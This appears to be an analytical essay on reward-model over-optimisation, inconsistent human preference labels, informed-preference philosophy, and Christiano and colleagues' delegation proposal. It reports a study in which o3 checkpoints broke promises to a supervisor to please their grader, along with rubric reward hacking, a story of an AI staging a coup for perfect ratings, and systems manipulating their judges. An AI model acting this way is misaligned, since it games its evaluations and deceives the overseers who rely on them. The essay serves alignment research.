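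*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.37 with their results in reinforcement learning and 0.26 with their results in best-of-n selection. It predicted both better than the two benchmarks it was compared with. Such tests can help to rule out poor reward models, but they are little help in choosing between good ones. Their responses are also prepared in advance, so they can't include the strange ones that training will produce because the reward model overrates them.

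### Learning to please the grader

In the 2022 experiments, a model drifted towards whatever raised its score. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes a model act on what it believes will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

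A model that optimises for its grader's approval usually behaves the same as one that optimises for what its developers intend, because graders mostly reward what developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers gave two copies of the same model different false beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy was taught that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a programming task that they couldn't finish without it.

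The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made this version much more honest, but learning that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty had little effect. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report.

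They also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models chose the grader's preference more often as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. On one measure of coding style, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on programming tests raised the grader's influence from 33 to 86 percentage points. The same kind of training raised it only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

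The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was clear in some tasks but doubtful in others. Still, it is a serious warning for any scoring system. A model that aims to please its grader has an incentive to predict which questions the grader will ask and neglect everything else. It may also be honest only while it believes the grader rewards honesty, so developers couldn't assume its answers would stay honest however hard they optimised the score.

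### What the remedies can fix

One remedy is to combine several evaluators by averaging their scores, using the lowest one, or subtracting a penalty when they disagree. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants of all three. If four evaluators make independent errors of equal variance, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a quarter. In the earlier example, this raises the expected value of a plan with score p from 0.5p to 0.8p.

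But if half of each evaluator's error variance comes from a mistake they all share, averaging four evaluators raises the expected value only to about 0.62p, and even an unlimited number can't raise it above 0.67p. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also concludes, more generally, that shared flaws limit the benefit of averaging. Without them, training on the average of n unbiased reward models approaches the best possible result, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

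Evaluators with different origins share fewer mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), reward models that were pretrained separately work better together than reward models that share pretraining and differ only in later training. Even so, some failures occur in all of them. Evaluators that all check the same things will miss the same problems. The paper also cites an experiment in which disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their errors, so agreement is poor evidence that a score is right.

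Limiting drift reduces the damage mostly by reducing the amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold reward a model could reach at a given distance from its starting point, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong enough penalty restored appropriateness, but only by keeping the model close to where it started, so coverage gained little. The penalty is most useful when the starting model already has the behaviour that matters. This may be why it helped in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments, which started from a model trained to be honest.

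Developers could also stop training when quality peaks, if they could tell when that happens. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that needs no outside judge. It measures how closely the model's ordinary responses resemble those it writes when given the rubric. In all four main training runs, the signal closely tracked the score from a panel of strong judges (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With a weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after that point. The signal can show when a model has begun to exploit a judge's mistakes, but the panel used the same rubric, so the signal may miss what the rubric leaves out.

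*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for cheating by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses as the training judge every 20 steps. A growing gap between their scores indicates cheating. Its remedy is to leave out some criteria at random at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. This makes it harder for the model to specialise in a few easy criteria, but it doesn't add missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defective rubrics before training starts, and presents this as an addition to safeguards used during training.

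Fresh human labels address a cause of over-optimisation more directly, because they cover the new kinds of response that training produces. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with new labels before each stage, the final gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The new labels therefore add βd log k to the gold reward. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 5, the reward is about 3.4 with one stage and 4.8 with four. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same at every stage, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of very short stages.

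Fresh labels work best on errors that people can recognise once they see them. If the labellers also had honest answers about each plan's effects, they could notice the first time a plan cut off the hospital's power, and later reward models could learn to score similar plans lower. But the gold reward in all these calculations stands for the labels people give. Gao and colleagues left out the gap between those labels and what people actually want, which is a second source of over-optimisation.

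## What human judgements measure once the facts are known

Suppose the SmartVault's evaluators have complete and honest answers about the plan that locks a cleaner in overnight, and about a second plan that lets the cleaner out but costs the owner $5,000 in extra guards. Both plans keep the diamond safe, and an evaluator picks the second.

Developers who train the system towards that plan infer from the choice that the evaluator prefers the plan, and would pick it again tomorrow or if the question were worded differently. They also infer that the plan is better, since a well-informed person prefers it. Either inference can be wrong even when the evaluator knows all the facts.

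### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which of two chatbot replies to the same query they would prefer to receive. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of cases overall, 73.9% when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better. The researchers therefore used only the "much better" judgements to test their models. They had already discarded 151 of their 972 main judgements because of incomplete replies, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour by raters.

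Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but even an exact figure of 68% would have more than one explanation. Suppose raters lean towards one reply in every pair and pick it 80% of the time. Their choices in two sessions then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Suppose instead that raters have a fixed view on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. The agreement is then 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, which is also 0.68.

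More comparisons will show which reply raters prefer if they tend to favour one, but if they choose at random, most of the pairs contain no preference to find. Choices split evenly by chance only train the reward model to score the two replies about equally. They do harm when something irrelevant, such as which reply appears first, biases them.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this happens often in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), especially on questions about values. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers to several of them were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion, but answered anyway. Ghafouri and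 colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds:

| What lies behind the response | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | A rater gives a routine greeting wildly different scores on two occasions | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| A preference made up on the spot | A rater judges a political answer by whichever consideration comes to mind | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
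| A fault in the measurement | Raters understand "helpful" in different ways | Rewrite the instructions or screen the raters |
| A genuine preference | A rater gives the same verdict later and under a different wording | Train on it, and preserve disagreement between raters |

Preferences that people form on the spot are a particular problem for any attempt to inform evaluators with honest answers. In a classic experiment, people chose differently when told that a treatment had a 90% survival rate than when told that it had a 10% mortality rate. Similarly, "nine of the ten guards will be unhurt" is as honest a report as "one of the ten guards will be hurt", but evaluators may approve the plan only if they read the first.

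Developers can test for such effects by repeating questions, rewording them and swapping the order of the responses, which helps to catch tired or hurried raters who settle for the first acceptable one. These tests don't show when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because both may be consistent. Researchers can find this out only by comparing how different groups respond to related questions, or by asking raters how they understood the instructions.

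Ghafouri and colleagues examined two existing datasets of human ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The removal pushed ratings in a particular direction, which should not happen if inconsistency is only random noise. This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, because removing raters also changes whose views count, and the inconsistent raters may have differed from the rest in other ways.

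Their claim is also narrower than their title suggests. They accept that people probably have stable preferences where one response is clearly better. They also think training on a weak preference can be defensible, for example when a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts.

### One score for people who disagree

Even raters with settled preferences may disagree, and a reward model has to fit one set of scores to all of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what those scores represent. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

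They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by their Borda count, a score from a voting rule. Up to a constant factor, an option's Borda count is

the sum, over every other option, of the share of people who prefer this option to that one

Suppose 55 people rank three plans A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count |
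|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B and A would also beat C in a vote. This happens because the average penalty is lowest when each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, so the option with the most wins in total scores highest. The fitted model predicts that only 37% of people prefer A to B, when 55% do, and offsets this with an overestimate that 73% prefer A to C.

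The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. Still, the example shows that the winner can depend on an option nobody would choose. If the developers left C out of the comparisons, A would win by 55 to 45. In RLHF, the options are the responses the language model happened to generate.

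B may be a reasonable choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank A last, so a committee might well settle on B as a compromise. The objection is that developers who use the standard method adopt this voting rule without deciding to.

### How much people care

Comparisons also don't record how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A chatbot trained on their feedback learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the few who need the money.

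Suppose 80% of users are wealthy, and mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point less valuable to each of them but 20 points more valuable to each low-income user. Mentioning it then raises the average value by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points. If low-income users gained only 2 points each, the average would change by −0.4, and leaving the grant out would be better. But in both cases, 80% of users prefer the answer without the grant. The comparisons are identical, so no method that uses only comparisons can give the right ranking both times. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit holds in general, even with unlimited data.

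They also show that the problem disappears if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option and that variation meets a mild condition. The reward model then ranks options by their average value. These assumptions may fairly describe raters who make careless mistakes about otherwise similar answers. They don't fit the grant, because the two groups' opinions of it differ systematically.

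An honest system could report that a student will not be able to afford college without the grant. Evaluators would then know how much was at stake for the student, but they would still have to decide how to weigh that against many people's mild annoyance. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against simply following whoever feels most strongly, since catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

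### Strategic answers

Another known weakness of Borda counts is that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with three plans, the 55 people who want A can claim that B is their last choice. The other 45 can respond by claiming that C is their first.

| What people report | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | 1.10 | **1.45** | 0.45 |
| The 55 put B last | **1.10** | 0.90 | 1.00 |
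| The 45 also put C first | 1.10 | 0.45 | **1.45** |

Each group's move gets it a better result than it would otherwise have had. Yet the final outcome is C, and all 100 people prefer B to C. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to make such moves, but users, companies or political groups have more reason if they know their feedback will shape a widely used model.

### Keeping disagreement visible

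Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. In one version, each response has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the probability that someone prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. If A averages 2, B averages 1 and both have a spread of 0.5, the formula predicts that 92% of people prefer A. If both have a spread of 2, it predicts 64%. The developers can then see that people disagree about these responses, where a single score would only have shown that A was slightly ahead.

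They tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model had no information about which instruction the rater had followed. The researchers then gave it pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce harmful text, and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one.

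| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating a range did not help by itself, and the average of the range did slightly worse than a single score. The improvement came from ranking responses by the low end, so that a response scored badly if either group of raters would have objected to it. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. Ranking by the low end is also a choice about whose objections count. It suits requests for dangerous instructions, but it could suppress useful information that a few people dislike.

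The 2026 results make it less clear which disagreements are worth preserving. A spread in the scores might come from people with different values, but it might also come from people who misread the question or had no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out which before they adopt methods that represent several points of view or fit a separate reward model to each user. Personal reward models also have a more basic limit, which is that some decisions affect more than one person. Two users can each have the style of answer they like, but the same plan affects both the owner of the diamond and the cleaner in the vault.

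### What a person would want with full information

Satisfying a person's preference may not be good for them, even if the preference is stable and no one else is affected. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the example of someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie, not knowing they have recently developed a severe allergy to cherries.

Many philosophers have nevertheless tried to define a person's good in terms of desire. A major attraction is that it seems impossible to benefit people by giving them things they will never take any interest in. To deal with cases like the pie, these philosophers replace what a person wants with what that person would want if they had the relevant information. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Hare among those who developed or endorsed such accounts. The idea resembles the proposal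 to give evaluators honest answers before they judge.

In 1979 Richard Brandt described a procedure for correcting desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly imagines the relevant facts as vividly as possible and at the right moment, and desires that would not survive this count as irrational. One difficulty is that hardly anyone has gone through the procedure. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* criticises Brandt for trying to distinguish desires that "would actually" fade from those that only conceivably would, since both claims are about something that has not happened.

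Another difficulty is that information can change a person's tastes, and so change what they want. Someone who fully appreciated caviar might want it every day, but a person who hasn't acquired the taste gains nothing from being served it. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem. It defines a person's good as what they would want their actual self to want if they considered their situation while "fully and vividly informed". The informed self acts as an adviser, so it can enjoy caviar itself and still recommend a different food to the actual self.

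### Many ways to present the same facts

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same facts can be presented in many ways and may move a person differently depending on the presentation. The evaluators in the vault case could read one sentence saying that the cleaner will spend eleven hours in the dark, watch a film of the whole night, or see the owner's accounts with the $5,000 marked in red. Each presentation could be accurate and vivid, and each might produce a different preference.

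Sobel's 2009 paper suggests a partial answer, although it was a reply to another critic, David Enoch. Enoch asked why information should matter if desires are what make things good. He pointed out that people check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and that if the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong. Sobel replies that the information is meant to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has them cleanse their palate between flavours, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't affect the result. The tester can do this without believing that one flavour is objectively best.

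By this standard, the accounts with the figure in red would present the cleaner's night poorly, because they show almost nothing of what the night would be like. The standard is less useful for choosing between the cleaner's and the owner's views of the night if both are accurate. Velleman's objection therefore leaves developers some choices about presentation, though fewer than it first seems to.

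### Lives that no one can compare

Full information would have to include what each possible life is like to live. Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could use all of this information. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of his argument, distinguishes two ways an adviser might try. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how the later ones feel. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, they may reach different verdicts at different times and have no obvious way to combine them.

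Connie Rosati made a related objection a year later. Norlin's (1995) review of her paper gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Appreciating each life fully requires being a different kind of person. An adviser who could become both kinds would need to change so completely that no stable personality remained to prefer one life to the other.

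One reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that the objection applies to a person who knows everything about their options, but not to one who knows as much as they are capable of knowing. Another reply, which *Against utilitarianism* attributes to Stephen Campbell, is to compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. A commenter on the same page would accept that some lives are incomparable. On this view, if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, neither life is better, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

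An adviser also probably does not need to feel the attraction of every life to judge it. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay on using such theories to guide AI systems, gives the example of heroin. A person who became addicted would find the drug overwhelmingly attractive, but an adviser can know this without counting it as a reason to take heroin.

These replies are good enough for most of the decisions evaluators face. People can weigh a night in a vault against $5,000 without living a thousand other lives. The objection is much stronger when a system's plans would change how people live and what they are like.

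### Whether the informed self is still the same person

Rosati's other objection is that people may have no reason to care what their informed selves want. For example, an informed self must be able to feel empathy to understand how tactless remarks hurt someone's friends, but an actual person who feels no empathy may not care what that self wants. Norlin compares this to a person who hates chocolate, who need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want them to.

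Railton's adviser must take the actual person's tastes into account but doesn't have to share them. But Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that the theory has no rule for how the adviser should do this. If the adviser converts to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require, and then wants the actual person to convert too, that person could reasonably refuse. Heathwood adds that the adviser might despise the actual person's ignorance and wish them ill. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because a benevolent adviser is one who wants what is good for the person.

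Shemmer tries to repair the theory by requiring that the adviser could justify the advice to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. The result is coherent, but Shemmer concludes that it doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being. Rosati herself was less sure of her point about identity. According to Shemmer, she allowed that an informed viewpoint could have authority if it addressed the concerns that made the person want advice.

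A more radical reply is to do without an informed self. Heathwood argues that the person's actual desires already explain what is wrong with eating the pie, because eating it satisfies one desire but frustrates many later ones, such as the desire not to be ill. An adviser could point this out without having different tastes or a different personality. This suggests that evaluators should ask mainly about consequences the affected people already care about, which is close to what those people would ask an honest system.

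Actual desires are a less reliable guide when the choice changes them. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers a person who will prefer whichever life they didn't choose. For example, someone might wish they were single if they marry, but wish they were married if they stay single. Their preferences then give no stable standard for judging the choice. Letting a person's future self decide (see the next section) would have the same problem.

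### The argument against preferences as the target

The case that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make against preferences as a target applies even to well-informed and stable ones. It rests on four claims, each of which rejects a common assumption:

1. People do not choose as if they were maximising a single score with some random error.
2. Rationality does not require people, or AI systems, to maximise such a score.
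3. Doing right by one person is not the same as satisfying that person's preferences.
4. Doing right by many people is not the same as satisfying the sum of their preferences.

The first claim rests partly on the biases and lack of common scales described earlier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also explain that people form preferences by evaluating their options against separate standards, such as honesty or comfort, and then weighing these against each other if they can. The resulting preference doesn't show the reasons behind it. For example, one evaluator might reject the vault plan because it humiliates the cleaner, and another for fear of a lawsuit. They would give the same label, but they would disagree about a plan that humiliated the cleaner legally.

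The second claim matters because of a well-known argument that anyone without a complete ranking can be exploited. Suppose a collector cannot rank a painting against a jewel. The collector swaps the jewel for the painting, then swaps the painting for the same jewel with a scratch on it, and ends up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following recent work in decision theory, reply that the collector can avoid this simply by refusing anything worse than an option already given up. The collector then turns down the scratched jewel without having to rank the painting. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that developers can easily train a system to leave options unranked.

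To support the third claim, they point out that preferences change. They call informed preferences a "partial solution" that works when people change their minds because they have learned something. Preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or addiction, and then neither the earlier nor the later preference is better informed. A system that aims to satisfy preferences could also do so by changing them. Developers therefore need some standard besides the preferences themselves to judge which changes are legitimate.

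Their fourth claim concerns the usual argument for adding preferences together, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system have complete, consistent preferences, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its score must be a weighted sum of the individual scores:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, and it doesn't apply to people who cannot rank all their options. Adding up preferences can also fail to settle what a system should do. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that one might give copyright holders a veto. They add that no company or government has an incentive to build a system that serves everyone's preferences impartially, and that trying to build one would concentrate enormous power.

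### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards negotiated for each role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. For example, it should admit uncertainty about what the user wants, help with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best, and refuse to harm others on the user's behalf. For the SmartVault, the standard might forbid locking anyone in. The system would then reject the cheaper plan without having to assign a monetary value to the cleaner's night locked inside.

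Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When raters judge whether a response is harmless, they usually apply a standard they have been given rather than report what they would enjoy reading, so their choices are evidence of what the standard requires. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, by contrast, said which reply they would prefer to receive. A reward model treats both kinds of answer the same way, although they measure different things.

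The people a system affects may not agree on a standard. If the system hardly affects outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each party use its own standard. Otherwise, they hope people will at least agree on minimum safety rules, and they suggest that a system could follow norms people would agree to if they negotiated fairly.

That last suggestion raises much of the same difficulty as informed preferences. To predict a hypothetical agreement, someone has to decide what information the negotiators have, how it is presented and how much they may change their minds. Raters also have to apply any standard to particular responses, and standards can be ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues give "helpful" as an example. Agreed standards do improve on preferences, because they give people other than the raters a say and can rule out some actions completely instead of weighing them against everything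 else.

### Preferences as a working target

The best defence of preferences treats them as evidence that developers can collect, check and correct, not as the definition of what is good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences can serve as proxies for people's values, and that a single score is reasonable for limited tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people are willing to weigh cost against quality.

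An ideal can also be useful when nobody can reach it. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* compares informed preferences to perfect play in chess. No computer can search every possible game, but programmers can use the definition of a winning position to work out what their shortcuts should approximate. The comment also describes a person who wants water and is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to them, contains bleach. A system that predicted the person's choice would hand over the glass. If it instead replaced the person's false belief with its own knowledge and kept their desire for water, it would fetch another glass, without having to settle whether a perfectly informed adviser is possible.

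Preferences also protect people from those who claim to know better. If informed users consistently dislike the results of a standard for good assistants, that is a strong reason to suspect the standard. A developer who ignored their complaints would need another way to find mistakes that the negotiators who wrote the standard might have made.

This defence is strongest when the stakes are modest, the raters are the people affected and a bad result can be reversed. Developers can then show raters the facts in more than one form, repeat some of the questions and change course when people complain. The defence is much weaker when a system can change what people want, because the system has then partly caused their later approval. It also fails for the cleaner in the vault, whose preferences are left out unless someone thinks to ask about them.

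## Whether answers to simple factual questions could be enough

Developers might be able to use a powerful AI system safely before anyone has settled what people value. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that honest answers to narrow questions would be enough for this. Such questions have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. The system would keep people safe and free to think, so that they could work out later what they want.

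### Leaving the hard questions for later

The vault's owner can keep a diamond safe before deciding whether to sell it, wear it or give it to a museum. Christiano's team sees protecting people as a similar task. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can take on the hard questions later.

The system would still have to know whether people are safe, but "safe" can be vague because the system only needs to be right about clear cases. While things are going well, people are plainly alive and healthy. Philosophers could argue over whether someone is still alive after a machine has replaced half their brain, but an evaluator who hears that the answer depends on the meaning of "alive" already has a good reason to reject the plan.

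Evaluators would mostly ask why things look normal. Suppose the predicted footage shows a family eating dinner. The usual explanation is that the family is fine and the camera works. But someone might have replaced the camera's data, played a video in front of the lens, built lifelike robots, or trained actors to look happy. Each of these takes extra work, because a fake can show almost anything and will show an ordinary dinner only if somebody designs it to. The answers only have to separate the usual explanation from all the others.

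This argument is good for the near future but weaker over several decades, because people might come to want changes to their own brains, and a rule that rejected every unclear case would block those changes. The plan therefore needs some way to pass decisions on to people who understand such changes.

### Why evaluators can't just ask which plan is best

Many plans would keep everyone safe, and the system still has to choose one. The obvious way to choose is by how good each plan's consequences would be. But that isn't a narrow question, because two people who knew everything that would happen could still disagree about the answer. Over the long term, people may even lack the ideas they need to answer it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an alien form of life has moral value.

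A deliberately silly story shows where this choice fits into their wider plan. Developers train an AI system called Cakey by rating its cakes from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 for the rest of time. To avoid this, the developers would try to obtain Cakey's knowledge without training a system to pursue high ratings:

1. They search for instructions that would let people, with AI help, make cakes as good as Cakey's.
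2. The best instructions may rely on a model of the world that nobody understands, so they use ELK to translate it into ideas such as people being alive.
3. People use the translated model to score predicted futures.
4. The developers train a reward model on those scores, and use it to train a new system.

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues believed that much of the plan's difficulty lay in the translation in step 2. Step 3 still needs a scoring rule that people can apply using only narrow answers.

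### A chain of delegates

The rule they sketch is a form of indirect normativity, which defines a good outcome by giving a procedure for finding one instead of describing it. They offer the rule to illustrate why narrow answers might suffice, and don't claim it is precise or ready to use.

Suppose the vault's owner has a system that is deciding whether to lock the doors tonight. The procedure has four steps:

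1. The system predicts the next 24 hours for each option. The owner asks narrow questions about the person they would be tomorrow, such as whether that person has eaten and whether anyone has hurt them.
2. The owner chooses which of these possible people they would most trust to make decisions. This will usually be a version of themselves from the next day, but it could be someone wiser, or someone else if the owner is about to die.
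3. The system predicts whom that person would choose in turn, and continues in this way through a long series of delegates.
4. The system takes the action that, according to its predictions, the last delegate would like most.

All of this happens before the system acts, using predictions of the delegates, so nobody has to wait for them to exist. The owner will probably choose a version of themselves who has eaten over one who has missed a meal. Nobody has to work out the long-term effects of a locked door at this stage. Later delegates will have learned more and may be able to judge matters the owner can't yet understand, such as the value of alien life.

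The last delegate resembles the fully informed adviser whom philosophers use to define a person's good. One objection is that people may have no reason to care what a very different version of themselves wants. The chain partly meets this objection, because somebody deliberately chose each delegate. But trust doesn't always pass along a chain, since the owner may trust tomorrow's self, who trusts the next day's, and so on, and still be horrified by the self a thousand days from now.

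In a more realistic version, each person would choose a probability distribution over delegates, because the future is uncertain, and the system would combine those delegates' opinions. Every delegate could also rate what was happening in the world, so that the last one didn't have to decide everything. People could get help with their choices, for example from two AI systems that debate which delegate to trust and settle factual disputes with narrow questions.

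### What the chain assumes

Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while the system carries out complex plans to gain resources and keep options open.
- People are content for AI systems to provide the basics, judged by today's moral views, and mostly wait for future people to decide the rest.
- The system can reason about what people want and will say at least as well as the ELK report does.
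- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of that kind too.

The system has to gain resources because it may have competitors. If other AI systems were seeking power for their own ends, a system that only kept its owner fed and housed could leave later delegates powerless. To see the need for resources, the system would only have to predict that the delegates would be unhappy with that outcome. It would not need to know what else they wanted, since money and security are useful for almost any purpose.

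Predicting a long series of delegates sounds very hard. Christiano and colleagues reply that a power-seeking system has a similar problem, because it must gain resources for future copies of itself, which will gain more for later copies. They hope that an equally capable system could reason about delegates in the same way. Beyond that, it would only need to understand what people mean by "safe" and how they want to develop.

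The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a power-seeking system needs good predictions mainly about likely futures. The owner's favourite delegate might live in a very unlikely future, which the system has had little reason to learn about. Restricting the choice to people much like those who will exist would make prediction easier but would exclude some of the wisest candidates.

The sketch also describes a system that serves one person, but Christiano and colleagues think it would apply almost unchanged to a system acting for a group, such as a company or a neighbourhood. In either case, a cleaner who isn't part of the group affects the score only if one of the delegates cares about cleaners.

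### Separating the judge from the world being judged

An AI system might get a high score more easily by changing its judges than by doing good work. For example, it could spend its effort on making its owner easy to please instead of earning money in a competitive economy and keeping the owner's options open.

| Plan | Rating from the person living in that future | Rating from one judge for both futures |
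|---|---|---|
| Earn money and keep options open | 7 | 7 |
| Make the owner easy to please | 10 | 2 |

If each person rates the future they live in, the system will choose to manipulate them. The proposal therefore has a person in one possible future judge another by asking today's system what would happen there, much as the SmartVault's evaluators ask about predicted footage. Making the people in a future easier to please then does not raise that future's score.

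The result still depends on who the judge is. If a person will regret their choice whether they marry or stay single, a married judge would favour staying single and a single judge would favour marriage. Christiano and colleagues accept that a judge's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world being judged. They list this among several serious complications but think the basic idea can probably work.

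Complaints from later delegates cause another difficulty. A delegate may find there is no food for the night because of something the system did weeks earlier. The system should predict this complaint and take account of it before it acts. But if the system had acted differently, that delegate might never have existed, and people may be reluctant to recommend a past in which they don't exist.

### Errors along the chain

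Each delegate might choose badly. If the risk is 1% at every step, the errors are independent, and nobody ever corrects one, the probability that a chain of 100 steps contains no bad choice is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a new delegate every day, 100 steps cover little more than three months. A 30-year chain would have about 11,000 steps, and for a 90% chance of no bad choices, the risk at each step could be no more than about one in 100,000.

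The result is very different if people can recover from mistakes. Suppose that after an error, each later step has a 10% chance of correcting it. As the chain grows, the probability that it is sound then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. The length of the chain therefore matters less than whether people who have gone wrong can still recognise their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk. What people do today affects who they become, and they rely on a long series of later selves to reach good conclusions. With AI, people can be as cautious about changing as they would be without it. Future people will also be able to build any tools that people could have built in 2021, including other kinds of AI. If they still can't work out what to do, Christiano and colleagues see little hope that anyone could.

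This is a good answer to the worry that delegation creates a new kind of risk, but it doesn't show that the risk stays the same size. In ordinary life, nobody searches through thousands of possible future selves for the one who will give the highest rating. Like any search guided by an imperfect reward, such a search tends to pick out errors that raise the score. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention a similar danger, that the person someone picks may be unusually likely to choose badly. They suggest that delegating to a range of people might be better than delegating to one.

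### The paperclip advertisement

The people in the chain would be unable to see some errors. In the report's main example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and starts spending a lot of time making them.

At each step, the viewer could ask whether they had eaten, whether anyone had hurt them and whether the cameras were working, and every answer would be reassuring. The viewer would keep trusting the next day's self until a delegate who loved paperclips rated the result excellent. The system would then have no incentive to warn the viewer about the advertisement, and might even help show it.

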